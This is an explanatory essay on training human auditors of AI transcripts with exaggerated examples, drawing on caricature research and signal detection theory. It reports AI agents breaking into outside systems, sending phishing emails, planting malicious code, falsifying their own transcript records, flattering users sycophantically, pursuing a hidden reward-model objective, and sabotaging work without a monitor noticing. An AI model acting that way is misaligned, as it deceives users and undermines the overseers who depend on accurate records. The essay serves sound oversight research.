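# Training human auditors with exaggerated examples of AI misbehavior

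## What auditors look for and what exaggeration is meant to teach

Training with exaggerated examples is a proposed way to prepare people to audit AI systems. An auditor looks for misbehavior mainly by reading transcripts, which record what someone asked the system to do, what it replied and what actions it took. Some misbehavior is faint enough that a careful reader can miss it. Auditors would practise first on transcripts in which someone has deliberately exaggerated the misbehavior, then move on to realistic ones. The idea comes from psychology, where experimenters have used caricatures to help people learn faces and have exaggerated the differences between similar things to help people tell them apart.

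### What an auditor does

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) defines alignment audits as "systematic investigations into whether models are pursuing hidden objectives." The company tested the method on a model that its own staff had secretly given a bad objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes any hidden or unintended behavior. The wider definition suits transcript reading better, because a transcript shows behavior and the auditor has to infer the objective.

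In a 2026 audit, for example, investigators examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, using an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and a Claude model to review those. For the incidents themselves, the investigators mainly read each action alongside the reasoning the model had written before taking it. They also cut transcripts off partway to ask the model questions, edited the evidence in front of it to see whether its behavior changed, and looked at its internal activations. They trusted the written reasoning and the answers most, because researchers have the most practice in interpreting them.

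Reading transcripts can mislead even people who know the models well. In its first report, in July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to an apparent mistake, because the models' reasoning regularly stated that the real targets were part of a simulation. The longer investigation concluded that this reasoning was biased. When separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, saw the outputs from its tools one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly drew that conclusion. An auditor who reads such a transcript from the top sees each piece of evidence alongside the model's interpretation of it.

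Outside auditors have less time. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI working out how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts. With that many transcripts, software does much of the sifting, and the cases that still need a person are presumably the less obvious ones.

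### Sycophancy, deception and sabotage

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs rather than true ones. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detectors that read a model's internal activations, contains a blatant case. A user says that stretching before exercise prevents all injuries, and the model, though instructed to correct errors clearly, replies "That's such a smart approach!" and keeps praising. In a subtle case, a model holds a stable view on an everyday question but reverses it once the user reveals a preference. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found such reversals at rates from 5% to 56% across models.

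That paper classes the reversals as a high degree of sycophancy, yet the reply can read like ordinary advice. An auditor who sees only the reply has no earlier answer to compare it with. Exaggeration is meant to make a misbehavior easier to notice, which is separate from how bad it is.

*AI Deception* (2025) describes systems that mislead human observers by manipulating language, actions or displayed capabilities, including by deliberately doing badly on a test. The news outlet The Record reported a blatant case from a British government security evaluation in 2026, in which an Anthropic agent invented online personas and sent phishing emails to real developers. Wijk and colleagues found deception that was much harder to see among agents at OpenAI. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified parts of the record. The falsifications they saw were all small, such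 as running a different command from the one the transcript showed.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to work, software or safeguards. The agent in the British evaluation also planted malicious code in a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the evaluation, and its *Incident Report* (2026) notes that such tests take place with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so the incident is a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs in normal use. Subtle sabotage is hidden inside competent work. *SHADE-Arena*, whose transcripts are reused in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), tests whether an agent can finish an innocent task properly while pursuing a harmful one without a monitor noticing. For example, a coding assistant might fix the bug it was given and, in the same change, loosen a check on who may log in.

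The boundaries between the three are less firm than this suggests. *AI Deception* counts sycophancy as a form of deception. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) treats it as a pattern in a model's output and assumes nothing about intent, which researchers can seldom observe. The second definition is more practical for training auditors, because a trainer can check whether a reply left an error uncorrected but not whether the system "wanted" to please.

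Even so, experts disagree about which subtle behaviors count as sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The average ratings were very reliable (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but individual ratings were not (0.18). When a model sided with the user's opinions, experts gave similar average ratings to open agreement (1.13) and to subtler means such as selective evidence (1.20). Ratings varied more for behavior towards the user as a person. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone scored 0.21, close to neutral. So a trainer who gradually tones down gross flattery may end up with an example that many experts would not call sycophantic, and an auditor who doesn't flag it has not clearly made a mistake.

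### From the exaggerated case to the subtle one

An exaggerated example is a transcript in which the feature that marks a misbehavior is stronger than it usually is. The stretching exchange could serve as one. A subtle case on the same topic might be a friendly reply that offers five good stretches and never mentions that the user's claim is false. Next to both belongs a benign counterpart, matched in topic, length and tone, which is just as friendly and does correct the claim. The proposal then rests on a chain of three steps:

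1. Exaggeration makes the telling feature visible.
2. The auditor learns to attend to that feature.
3. The attention persists when the feature is faint.

Research on perceptual learning, the change in perception that comes from practice or repeated exposure, gives some general support for training with exaggerated examples. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests, among other things, ordering examples from easy to hard and starting with caricatured examples when categories closely resemble each other. Training that starts with an enlarged difference and shrinks it towards its real size is called fading. The aim is transfer, or better performance on cases that differ from the training cases. For auditors, these are subtle transcripts they have not seen before.

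Each step can fail. Exaggeration can enlarge the wrong feature. The missing correction is what marks the stretching reply as sycophantic, and the gushing only accompanies it. But someone trying to make the reply more sycophantic will probably add praise, because praise is easy to add and there is no correction left to remove.

Even when the feature is obvious, an auditor may learn to look for something else, such as exclamation marks, if the benign counterparts happen to have fewer of them. An auditor may also notice the feature but not know what it implies. Sheshadri and colleagues saw something similar when they had an AI investigator audit 56 models with implanted misbehaviors. Tools that found good evidence did not always improve its audits, in part because it could not separate signal from noise or failed to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. Human auditors may do better, but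 showing them a feature does not by itself teach them what it implies.

Attention trained on exaggerated examples may also fail to carry over to subtler ones. After a dozen grovelling replies, a merely agreeable one can look harmless. The perceptual research doesn't guarantee transfer, since most of it concerns vision, and researchers often take a lack of transfer to new contexts as a sign that the change was perceptual. Auditors also need to know code to spot a weakened login check, and perceptual training won't teach them that.

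### Two related proposals

Tom Davidson's *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes producing deceptions on purpose so that people can learn to detect them. Developers would train a "persuader" AI to convince people of statements the developers already know to be true or false. An "analyser" AI would study the conversations and describe the manipulation techniques in terms a person could check. Narrow "detector" AIs would learn to recognise those techniques. The persuader would then try again on people who have a detector's help, and the cycle would repeat until no new techniques appeared.

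Human training is a small part of Davidson's proposal, which suggests educating overseers about the biggest threats, designing training programs, and testing whether they reduce people's vulnerability. The larger difference from training with exaggerated examples is in the examples themselves. A persuader is rewarded for succeeding, and people are less likely to fall for a trick they notice, so its training should tend to remove visible signs. Exaggerated examples would show more clearly how the deception works, though they would deceive people less effectively. Davidson's material would therefore suit the harder part of a course, or its final test, better than the beginning.

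Davidson wants to measure how much more often a technique occurs in arguments for false conclusions than in arguments for true ones. This would help whoever makes the exaggerated examples choose which techniques to include. A technique three times as common in arguments for false conclusions is worth teaching, but an emotional appeal that is equally common in both is a poor marker, however vividly it is exaggerated.

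Davidson also lists limits, several of which apply to auditor training. Some deceptions depend on the details of one subject, so nobody can learn them ahead of time. In others, the AI leaves something out, such as any praise for a group it wants to undermine, and the omission shows up only in statistics over many replies. The research could also do harm if powerful techniques leaked before defenses were in place. Overall, Davidson guesses that the benefits could be fairly large or slight.

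A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has a different aim. The author worries that helpful, well-mannered AI systems will lull people into handing over responsibility. The post asks what would happen if developers amplified the bad behavior, so that AI systems betrayed users or sabotaged their work often enough for most users to experience it. One precedent the author cites is Netflix, which shuts down its own services at random so that its engineers build software that can survive failures. The author concedes that the change would not make the systems any safer and that no lab would adopt it.

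This proposal would change the products people rely on, whereas auditor training changes only practice material. It also aims to make users generally wary. A user whose assistant has betrayed them once has a reason to distrust it, but no matched benign cases to learn from and no feedback on which later replies to distrust.

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that uses exaggerated cases to train people to audit AI systems and then tests them on subtle cases. The nearest match was *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which includes tasks in detecting deceptive assistants and examines whether people and AI together can catch deception better than either alone.

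### Telling skill from wariness

Wariness and skill both raise the number of misbehaving transcripts an auditor catches, so a count of catches cannot distinguish them. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of misbehaving transcripts that the auditor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign transcripts that the auditor flags. From these come two measures:

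d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes about −1.64 and 95% becomes about 1.64. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the auditor separates misbehaving from benign transcripts, regardless of how readily they flag. An auditor with a d′ of zero does no better than chance. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the auditor requires before flagging. It is positive for auditors who are reluctant to flag and negative for those who flag readily. Both formulas assume, as a convenient approximation, that the auditor's impressions of benign and misbehaving transcripts follow normal curves of equal spread.

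Suppose an auditor flags 50% of misbehaving transcripts and 5% of benign ones. Then d′ = 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64, and c = −½(0 − 1.64), or about 0.82. This auditor can distinguish misbehaving transcripts from benign ones but applies a strict standard for flagging them. The table compares this result with two hypothetical outcomes of training.

| Auditor | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
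| Before training | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| After training, warier only | 79.4% | 20.6% | 1.64 | 0 |
| After training, more skilled | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

The two kinds of training look equally good if only hits are counted. In a batch of 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which show misbehavior, either auditor would catch about 16, up from 10. But the warier auditor would also flag about 202 innocent transcripts, and the more skilled one about 49. If the EA Forum proposal worked as hoped, it would mostly make auditors warier. Training on exaggerated examples has to raise d′ on the right transcripts, because d′ depends on the set of transcripts being judged. The same person could have a d′ of 3 on exaggerated examples and 0.5 on subtle ones.

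## Measuring what auditors miss before training

Anyone planning to train auditors with exaggerated examples should first find out what those auditors miss without training. The training can help only with misbehavior that is evident in the transcript but that auditors overlook. A baseline test before training measures how many such cases there are and provides the score that trained auditors have to beat.

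In most research on whether people notice sycophancy, ordinary users rate a chatbot they have just talked to. Auditors have a different task, so these studies can suggest which cases to test but cannot replace testing the auditors themselves.

### What users notice

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Every chatbot opened with a balanced overview. Two switched to the user's side after the user stated an opinion, and the other two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot in each pair praised the user, while the other kept a neutral tone. Afterwards, each person rated how authentic their chatbot seemed on a scale from 1 to 7.

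| Chatbot's tone | Kept a balanced view | Moved to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Changing sides to agree with the user made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more so. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Participants' comments fit this result. Twenty-six people who met the chatbot that both praised and agreed were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man." A man whose neutral chatbot had instructions to agree with him thought it agreed because he had made good arguments.

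Sun and Wang's study is better evidence that people excuse a chatbot's agreement when it comes without compliments than that they fail to notice it. *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), the University of Florida's summary of the study, concludes that without compliments the shifts of opinion became "much less noticeable." The experiment does not establish that, because someone can notice that a chatbot has come round to their view and still think it sincere. Participants also rated how far the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to theirs, and those ratings averaged 4.58 for the chatbots that changed sides and 4.01 for the ones that did not. So people did detect the shifts to some degree, although this comparison pools the complimentary and neutral chatbots. The gap is modest, given that Sun and Wang deliberately made the contrast sharp, and people thought even the balanced chatbots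 had adjusted a fair amount.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates each tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot tended to endorse students' mistaken ideas, and the other tended to correct them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one.

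Interviewers then asked the students whether the two chatbots had differed. Twelve had noticed no difference, five mentioned only things like formatting or depth of explanation, and seven described something related to sycophancy. The paper's headline figure, that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, combines the first two groups. With so few participants, the share of similar students who would notice no difference could plausibly be from 31% to 69%. Some students had seen that the replies differed but attributed this to how they had asked their questions.

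Yet the difference was visible in a direct comparison. To check the chatbots, Bo and colleagues had an outside annotator with machine-learning expertise compare replies to mistaken questions. The annotator judged the agreeable chatbot more validating in 77% of the comparisons and the correcting one in only 3%. The annotator saw both replies side by side and knew what to compare, while the students were fixing a program and had no reason to suspect that the chatbots differed. Auditors are somewhere in between, because they are told to look for misbehavior but usually have no second reply to compare.

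Asking people directly about sycophancy seems to help. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies at five levels of validation, and people's sycophancy ratings followed the intended order. Their trust, however, rose with validation up to a point and then fell, so a trainer who measured only trust could mistake a mildly sycophantic reply for a good one.

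*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a larger scale, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to come back for advice. They often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective," "fair" or "honest."

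Each participant encountered only one version, so these ratings don't measure whether people could have told the two apart. They do show that researchers measuring a baseline shouldn't ask auditors to rate the quality of a reply and then count low ratings as detections. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval, so the benign version of a transcript about a personal dispute may need to show the AI openly disagreeing with the user.

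Users do not always prefer sycophancy either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found little evidence that users' choices push developers towards more harmful forms of it, and in its experiment AI advice improved accuracy on average. Because the results are mixed, user approval cannot be used to measure whether people detect sycophancy.

### Whether a warning would be enough

If auditors miss sycophancy only because nobody told them to expect it, a warning would take much less effort than a course. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on users by having 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Participants saw either no label or one of three banners: one stating that the chatbot was AI, one adding that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one that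 also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably make people less convinced that they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. Small benefits remain possible. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the data cannot rule out a slightly larger reduction in people's belief that they were right. They also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels failed to prevent overconfidence after political discussions with sycophantic AI.

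These results concern resisting sycophancy, which is harder than noticing it. A user can recognise flattery and still enjoy it or act on it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, mention two users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic and yet sank further into false beliefs. An auditor only has to notice the sycophancy. Someone reading about a stranger's quarrel has no behavior of their own to defend, and people may find it easier to believe that a chatbot is flattering somebody else than that it is flattering them. This advantage could disappear when the auditor shares the user's opinion, because the chatbot's agreement then looks accurate. A baseline can check for this by including transcripts from users on both sides of a contested question and recording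 each auditor's own opinion.

Every participant in the warning experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether the warnings would lower trust in an honest one just as much. The drop in trust could reflect a better ability to tell the two apart, which sensitivity measures, or more wariness in general, which criterion measures. A short written briefing is still worth trying with auditors. Half of them could receive one before a baseline test that includes benign transcripts, and a training course would then have to do better than the briefing.

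### What an informed reader can infer

Chandra and colleagues also built a mathematical model that shows why knowing about sycophancy doesn't fully protect a user. The simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true or false and begins at even odds. Each round of conversation goes as follows:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
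3. With probability π, the chatbot answers sycophantically, giving whatever answer best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it reports one of its two pieces at random.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. A naive user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, reaches this level of certainty more often as π rises, and does so in half of all conversations when π is 1. An informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π along the way, is misled much less often, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards,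 the risk to the informed user falls because they quickly recognise the sycophancy and stop trusting the answers.

The milder chatbot is harder to catch because its replies differ less from those of an impartial one. While the user is undecided, an impartial chatbot will support the stated opinion in about 5 of 10 replies. With π at 0.8, the expected number is 9, which soon looks suspicious. With π at 0.1, it is 5.5, which nobody could distinguish from 5 in a single short conversation. Over 1,000 such replies, the expected counts would be 550 for the milder chatbot and 500 for the impartial one, a gap of about three standard errors.

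This simulated user takes in every reply and reasons perfectly, so when it is misled, the cause is weak evidence rather than inattention. Exaggerated examples can't fix that kind of error, though reading more conversations from the same system could. The simulated user depends on the chatbot for facts, whereas a real auditor can look things up, but even that has limits. When Chandra and colleagues restricted the chatbot to true statements but let it choose which ones to report, informed users were still misled, and more often than by the chatbot that could invent evidence. An auditor who checked each statement in such a conversation would find them all true.

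### Hidden objectives and sabotage

The best-known test of whether people can find a model's hidden objective is the auditing game in Anthropic's 2025 work. Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted would get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training, even when the result was bad for users. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data all identified the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not identify it.

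The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing itself, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns a person can interpret. Reading skill surely helped them, since someone had to recognise a suspicious document or an odd reply. But the game's results don't separate the effect of that skill from the effect of access. They also don't show that access made a difference, because only one team lacked it. If access had been irrelevant and one team was bound to fail, the team without access would still have been the one to fail one time in four.

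The game is also hard to use as a baseline for transcript reading. An auditor can see the misplaced chocolate in a recipe, but the recipe doesn't contain the reason for it, so someone who fails to guess the objective from a few such replies may still have noticed the chocolate. A test of reading has to ask auditors about the behavior and score any theory about its cause separately.

Anthropic's 2026 audit of overtly sabotaging models is a relatively easy test. An overt saboteur already resembles an exaggerated example, so catching one doesn't show how well auditors would detect a single loosened check in otherwise competent work. The audit also tests a whole process, in which software can find the suspicious transcript before any person reads it. To measure what reading contributes, a trainer would have to give every auditor the same transcripts, first without tools and then with them.

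Some sabotage is impossible to detect from the transcript alone. If an agent falsifies the record of a command, as some did at OpenAI, the reader sees an ordinary command. To catch the falsification, auditors need an independent log of what the computer did.

### Sorting the misses

A useful baseline therefore has to record why auditors missed each case as well as how many they missed. There are three main reasons. The auditor may not have seen the telling passage, may have seen it without judging it wrong, or may have had a transcript in which the misbehavior was not visible. The following procedure separates them:

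1. Collect misbehaving transcripts at several strengths, along with their benign counterparts. The trainer should know which are which from how they were produced, because labels based on reading alone would leave out whatever readers miss.
2. Tell a few specialists what the misbehavior is and ask them to point to the passage that shows it. For an omission, this is the claim that the reply should have corrected. Give them some benign transcripts with the same description, since people who have been told to expect sabotage may find it anywhere. If they do no better on a misbehaving transcript than on its benign counterpart, treat the misbehavior as not visible.
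3. Have auditors read the whole set under normal working conditions. They flag the transcripts they think show misbehavior and mark any passage that gave them pause, even in transcripts they don't flag.
4. Afterwards, show each auditor the telling passages from the visible cases they missed, mixed with passages from benign transcripts, and ask whether each one is acceptable.

If an auditor marked the passage on the first reading but didn't flag it, they saw it but didn't judge it wrong. If they didn't mark it but object to it on the second showing, the miss counts as a failure to see. If they still find it acceptable, the miss counts as an error of judgement, because noticing the passage earlier would not have led them to flag it. The second showing may make auditors suspicious of everything, and the benign passages are a check on this. If auditors object to many of those too, some of the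 apparent failures to see were probably due to caution on the second showing.

Suppose 12 auditors each read 40 misbehaving transcripts, for a total of 480 readings, and miss the misbehavior in 200. In 60 of those misses, the specialists could find nothing in the transcript either. To catch these, auditors would need more access, such as execution logs or the chance to ask the system the same question again with the opposite opinion attached. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *LLM Sycophancy*, found that Reddit users already do something similar. They detect sycophancy by comparing platforms and testing for inconsistent answers, neither of which is possible with only a single transcript.

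In another 50 misses, the auditor saw the passage or had it pointed out and still thought it acceptable. Some of these auditors may need to learn more about the subject, such as what a changed line of code permits. Others may hold a defensible view, since the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed differed considerably over what counts as sycophantic. Clearer definitions would help resolve such disagreements, while making the behavior more extreme would only avoid them.

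In the remaining 90 misses, the auditor passed over something they recognised as misbehavior once they looked at it. These misses are the only clear target for training with exaggerated examples. If the training corrected all of them and changed nothing else, the auditors' hit rate would rise from 58% to 77%.

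## Checking the premise against research on caricatured faces

Exaggerated examples can correct these oversights only if studying an enlarged feature makes people better at noticing it at its real size. Psychologists have tested a similar idea with faces, and found that people who briefly study a moderately caricatured face often recognise the true face better than people who studied the true face. But some of the findings that seem to support the training concern a different question, and faces differ from transcripts in two ways that limit how far any of the findings apply to auditing.

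### How a computer draws a caricature

A computer draws a caricature by comparing a face with an average face and enlarging every difference by the same factor:

caricature = average + k × (face − average)

When k is 1, the face stays as it is. A k above 1 gives a caricature, and a k between 0 and 1 gives an anticaricature, which is blander than the true face. Suppose the average nose is 50 mm long and one man's is 54 mm. With k at 1.5, his nose becomes 50 + 1.5 × 4 = 56 mm long. With k at 0.5, it shrinks to 52 mm. If his mouth is only 0.4 mm wider than average, the same caricature makes it 0.6 mm wider than average, which nobody would notice. The formula exaggerates whatever is unusual about the person and barely changes the rest, so the artist doesn't have to decide which features are distinctive.

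In *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (1987), Rhodes, Brennan and Carey used a program by Brennan that stored each face as 169 points joined into 37 lines. The program aligned the face's pupils with those of the average face, then moved every point further from its counterpart.

Caricaturing also increases the differences between faces. A second man with a 52 mm nose differs from the first by 2 mm, but their caricatures have noses of 53 and 56 mm, a difference of 3 mm. The difference is always multiplied by k, whichever average the artist uses, because the average cancels out when one caricature is subtracted from the other.

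### Seeing a caricature and studying one

Psychologists distinguish the caricature effect, in which people tested with a caricature recognise it more easily than the true face, from the reverse-caricature effect, in which studying a caricature beforehand helps people recognise the true face. Only the reverse-caricature effect is relevant to training auditors, since the transcripts they read at work will not be exaggerated.

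In the 1987 experiment on the caricature effect, twenty graduate students tried to name members of their own department from line drawings. On average, they took 3.2 seconds to identify a caricature with k at 1.5, 6.4 seconds for a true drawing and 12.3 seconds for an anticaricature with k at 0.5. But they were no more accurate with caricatures. They named 33% of the caricatures, 38% of the true drawings and 27% of the anticaricatures, and differences of that size could easily be chance. When Rhodes and colleagues asked which drawing was the best likeness, the average choice was exaggerated by about 16%. Undergraduates who didn't know the people and compared the drawings with photographs preferred the true drawings.

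The speed advantage may be partly due to the drawings' lack of detail. They had no shading or hair color, and people found even the undistorted ones hard to identify. *Effects of Caricaturing in Shape or Color on Familiarity Decisions* reports no benefit from caricaturing faces that participants already knew, though exaggerated shape did help with unfamiliar ones. It cites Lee and Perrett's argument that caricatures help with familiar faces mainly when something hampers recognition, such as a very brief glimpse.

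Six experiments from the Australian National University are probably relevant too. In *Caricaturing as a General Method to Improve Poor Face Recognition*, Dawel, Wong and colleagues (2018) had people learn to put names to faces. Caricaturing helped people recognize blurred faces and faces of another race, and it helped older adults (average age 71). These gains were at least as large as those for young adults viewing sharp images of own-race faces. But the summary of results does not distinguish between the version of each face people studied and the version they saw at test, so it can't count as evidence for the reverse-caricature effect.

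The group's practical aims also point towards the caricature effect. In the earlier *A new theoretical approach to improving face recognition*, Irons, McKone and colleagues (2014) imagined patients with damaged central vision holding a tablet computer that caricatures the faces they look at. The equivalent for auditors would be software that exaggerates each transcript on the screen. That might be worth building, but it would be a reading aid and would not train auditors.

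### What studying a caricature does for the true face

Rodríguez, Bortfeld and colleagues (2009), in *The Reverse-Caricature Effect Revisited*, tested the effect that matters for auditors in three experiments with 292 students. Each student studied ten faces and then had to pick them out among thirty new ones. One group studied true faces and saw true faces at test, another studied caricatures and saw true faces at test, and a third saw caricatures both times. The first two groups took the same kind of test, so any reliable difference between them has to come from what they studied.

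Students who had studied caricatures were better at recognising the true faces in all three experiments. Their advantage in d′, converted from the reported statistical tests, was about 0.57 standard deviations when they saw each face twice for three seconds, and 0.80 when they saw it once for three seconds. It was 0.68 in the last experiment, where students saw each face once for six seconds and the test faces were turned by up to five degrees so that matching one picture to another would not be enough. These effects are fairly large for so little study. Because d′ measures sensitivity, a greater readiness to call faces familiar doesn't explain them.

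The "true" faces in these experiments had also been altered. Rodríguez and colleagues first adjusted all the faces to be equally far from the average, then looked for the smallest pair of exaggeration levels that made a reliable difference to recognition. They settled on a k of 1.21 for the caricatures and 0.79 for the faces they called veridical. So the students were tested on faces slightly blander than the adjusted originals, after studying versions about one and a half times as distinctive as the test faces. This comparison is arguably more relevant to auditors, because subtle cases are fainter than usual, but the results don't show what a 21% exaggeration achieves.

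The three experiments extended a crossover study from 2000, in which psychologists varied the form of the face independently at study and at test. Twenty-five students studied 32 faces for a minute each, half of them true and half caricatured (k of about 1.35). The test showed half of the faces in each set in the other form and added 32 new faces. Another 25 students did the same with extreme caricatures (k of about 1.7). The table gives the share of faces that students said they had seen before.

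| Form at study | Form at test | Moderate caricatures | Extreme caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Caricature | True | 90.0% | 85.5% |
| True | Caricature | 63.0% | 39.5% |
| Caricature | Caricature | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| Not studied | True | 26.8% | 40.2% |
| Not studied | Caricature | 14.2% | 12.0% |

Studying a moderate caricature raised recognition of the true face from 83.5% to 90.0%. Which form of the face people studied accounted for about 29% of the variation in these hit rates. d′, a measure of how well people tell studied faces from new ones, rose from 1.59 to 1.90 when calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

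Studying an extreme caricature gave no such benefit. The psychologists did report one, on a different index of sensitivity, but it came from how they counted false alarms. For faces that changed form between study and test, they averaged the false alarm rates for new true faces and new caricatures. New caricatures were easy to reject, which lowered the average and made the students seem better at telling old faces from new ones. But the risk of a false alarm on a new true face is the same however the old faces appeared at study. If both conditions use the rate for new true faces, d′ is 1.33 after studying true faces and 1.31 after studying extreme caricatures.

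The table also shows why one effect can't be treated as evidence for the other. The same experiment produced a reverse-caricature effect and the opposite of the caricature effect. Students who had studied a true face were much worse at recognising its caricature, and worse still when the caricature was extreme.

Extreme caricatures also seem to have affected judgements of ordinary faces. Students called 40% of new true faces familiar when the other faces included extreme caricatures, against 27% when they included moderate ones. The psychologists suggested that ordinary new faces looked more familiar alongside extreme caricatures. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* cites a related finding that true faces look more average to people who have adapted to caricatures. Grovelling replies could similarly make mildly sycophantic ones look more normal to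 auditors.

### Training over several weeks

*Enhancement of face-sensitive ERPs in older adults induced by face recognition training* (Limbach, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2018) tested something closer to a training course than a single session of studying faces. In the study, 24 older adults trained in twelve one-hour sessions while another 24 waited. At each session, participants learned the names, occupations and hobbies of eight new people, then practised matching and recognising their faces. They saw each face in its true form and as a caricature with k = 1.5.

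Between the first six sessions of the course and the last six, participants' accuracy rose from 64.7% to 69.0% in the learning task and from 79.4% to 83.1% in the recognition task. Every session showed the faces of new people, so the gains extended to new faces, but practice at the tasks could have produced them. In one of the matching tasks, participants became faster but less accurate.

The test given before and after the course was more demanding, because it used new faces and a different procedure. The trained group's d′ went from 1.31 to 1.39, while the waiting group's fell from 1.66 to 1.49. The difference between these changes was not statistically reliable (p = 0.079), and most of it came from the waiting group's decline. With famous faces, neither group's d′ changed. The trained group's electrical brain responses to faces grew stronger, so the course had some effect, even though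 test performance did not reliably improve.

A later pilot was more encouraging. *Neurocognitive effects of a training program for poor face recognizers* (2022) describes 48 young adults with poor face recognition, divided into three groups of 16. Two groups trained for six sessions over three weeks, studying ten unfamiliar faces per session. One group's faces had exaggerated shape, and the other's had exaggerated texture (the look of the skin and other surfaces). The third group waited without training. Training on shape improved face matching in the training tasks and, to some extent, on a standard matching test. Training on texture markedly improved scores on a standard test of learning new faces. Some of the gains therefore extended to new faces, and which ability improved depended on whether shape or texture was exaggerated.

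The participants had qualified for the pilot by scoring badly on these same tests, so many of them would probably have scored higher the second time even without training. Comparing them with the waiting group corrects for this, but only roughly with 16 people. A larger problem is that neither study included a group that practised for just as long on true faces alone, so the results don't show whether caricatures helped more than ordinary practice would have.

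### Three explanations and their predictions for faint cases

Psychologists disagree about why caricatures work, and for auditors the disagreement is practical, because each explanation leads to a different expectation about faint cases.

People may remember a face by how it differs from an average face. A caricature differs in the same direction as the true face, only further. Rhodes and colleagues thought their 1987 results were consistent with this idea. If it is right, studying a caricature teaches the direction. Auditors who learned the direction of misbehaviour from exaggerated examples should then recognise subtle cases, which differ from normal behaviour in the same direction but by less, as long as the exaggerated examples did not also shift their sense of what is normal.

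A second explanation is that people may remember a face by its own measurements, without comparing it to an average, and that caricatures may be memorable because they are distinctive. Most faces have fairly ordinary features, so, as Irons and colleagues explain, there are fewer similar faces that people could confuse with a caricature. *Coding spatial variations in faces and Simple shapes* (1998) reports experiments that tested the two explanations against each other. Participants tried to recognise true images, caricatures, anticaricatures and images distorted "laterally", in a direction other than towards or away from the average. The results favoured the second explanation, that people remember the measurements themselves and that caricatures are effective because they are distinctive.

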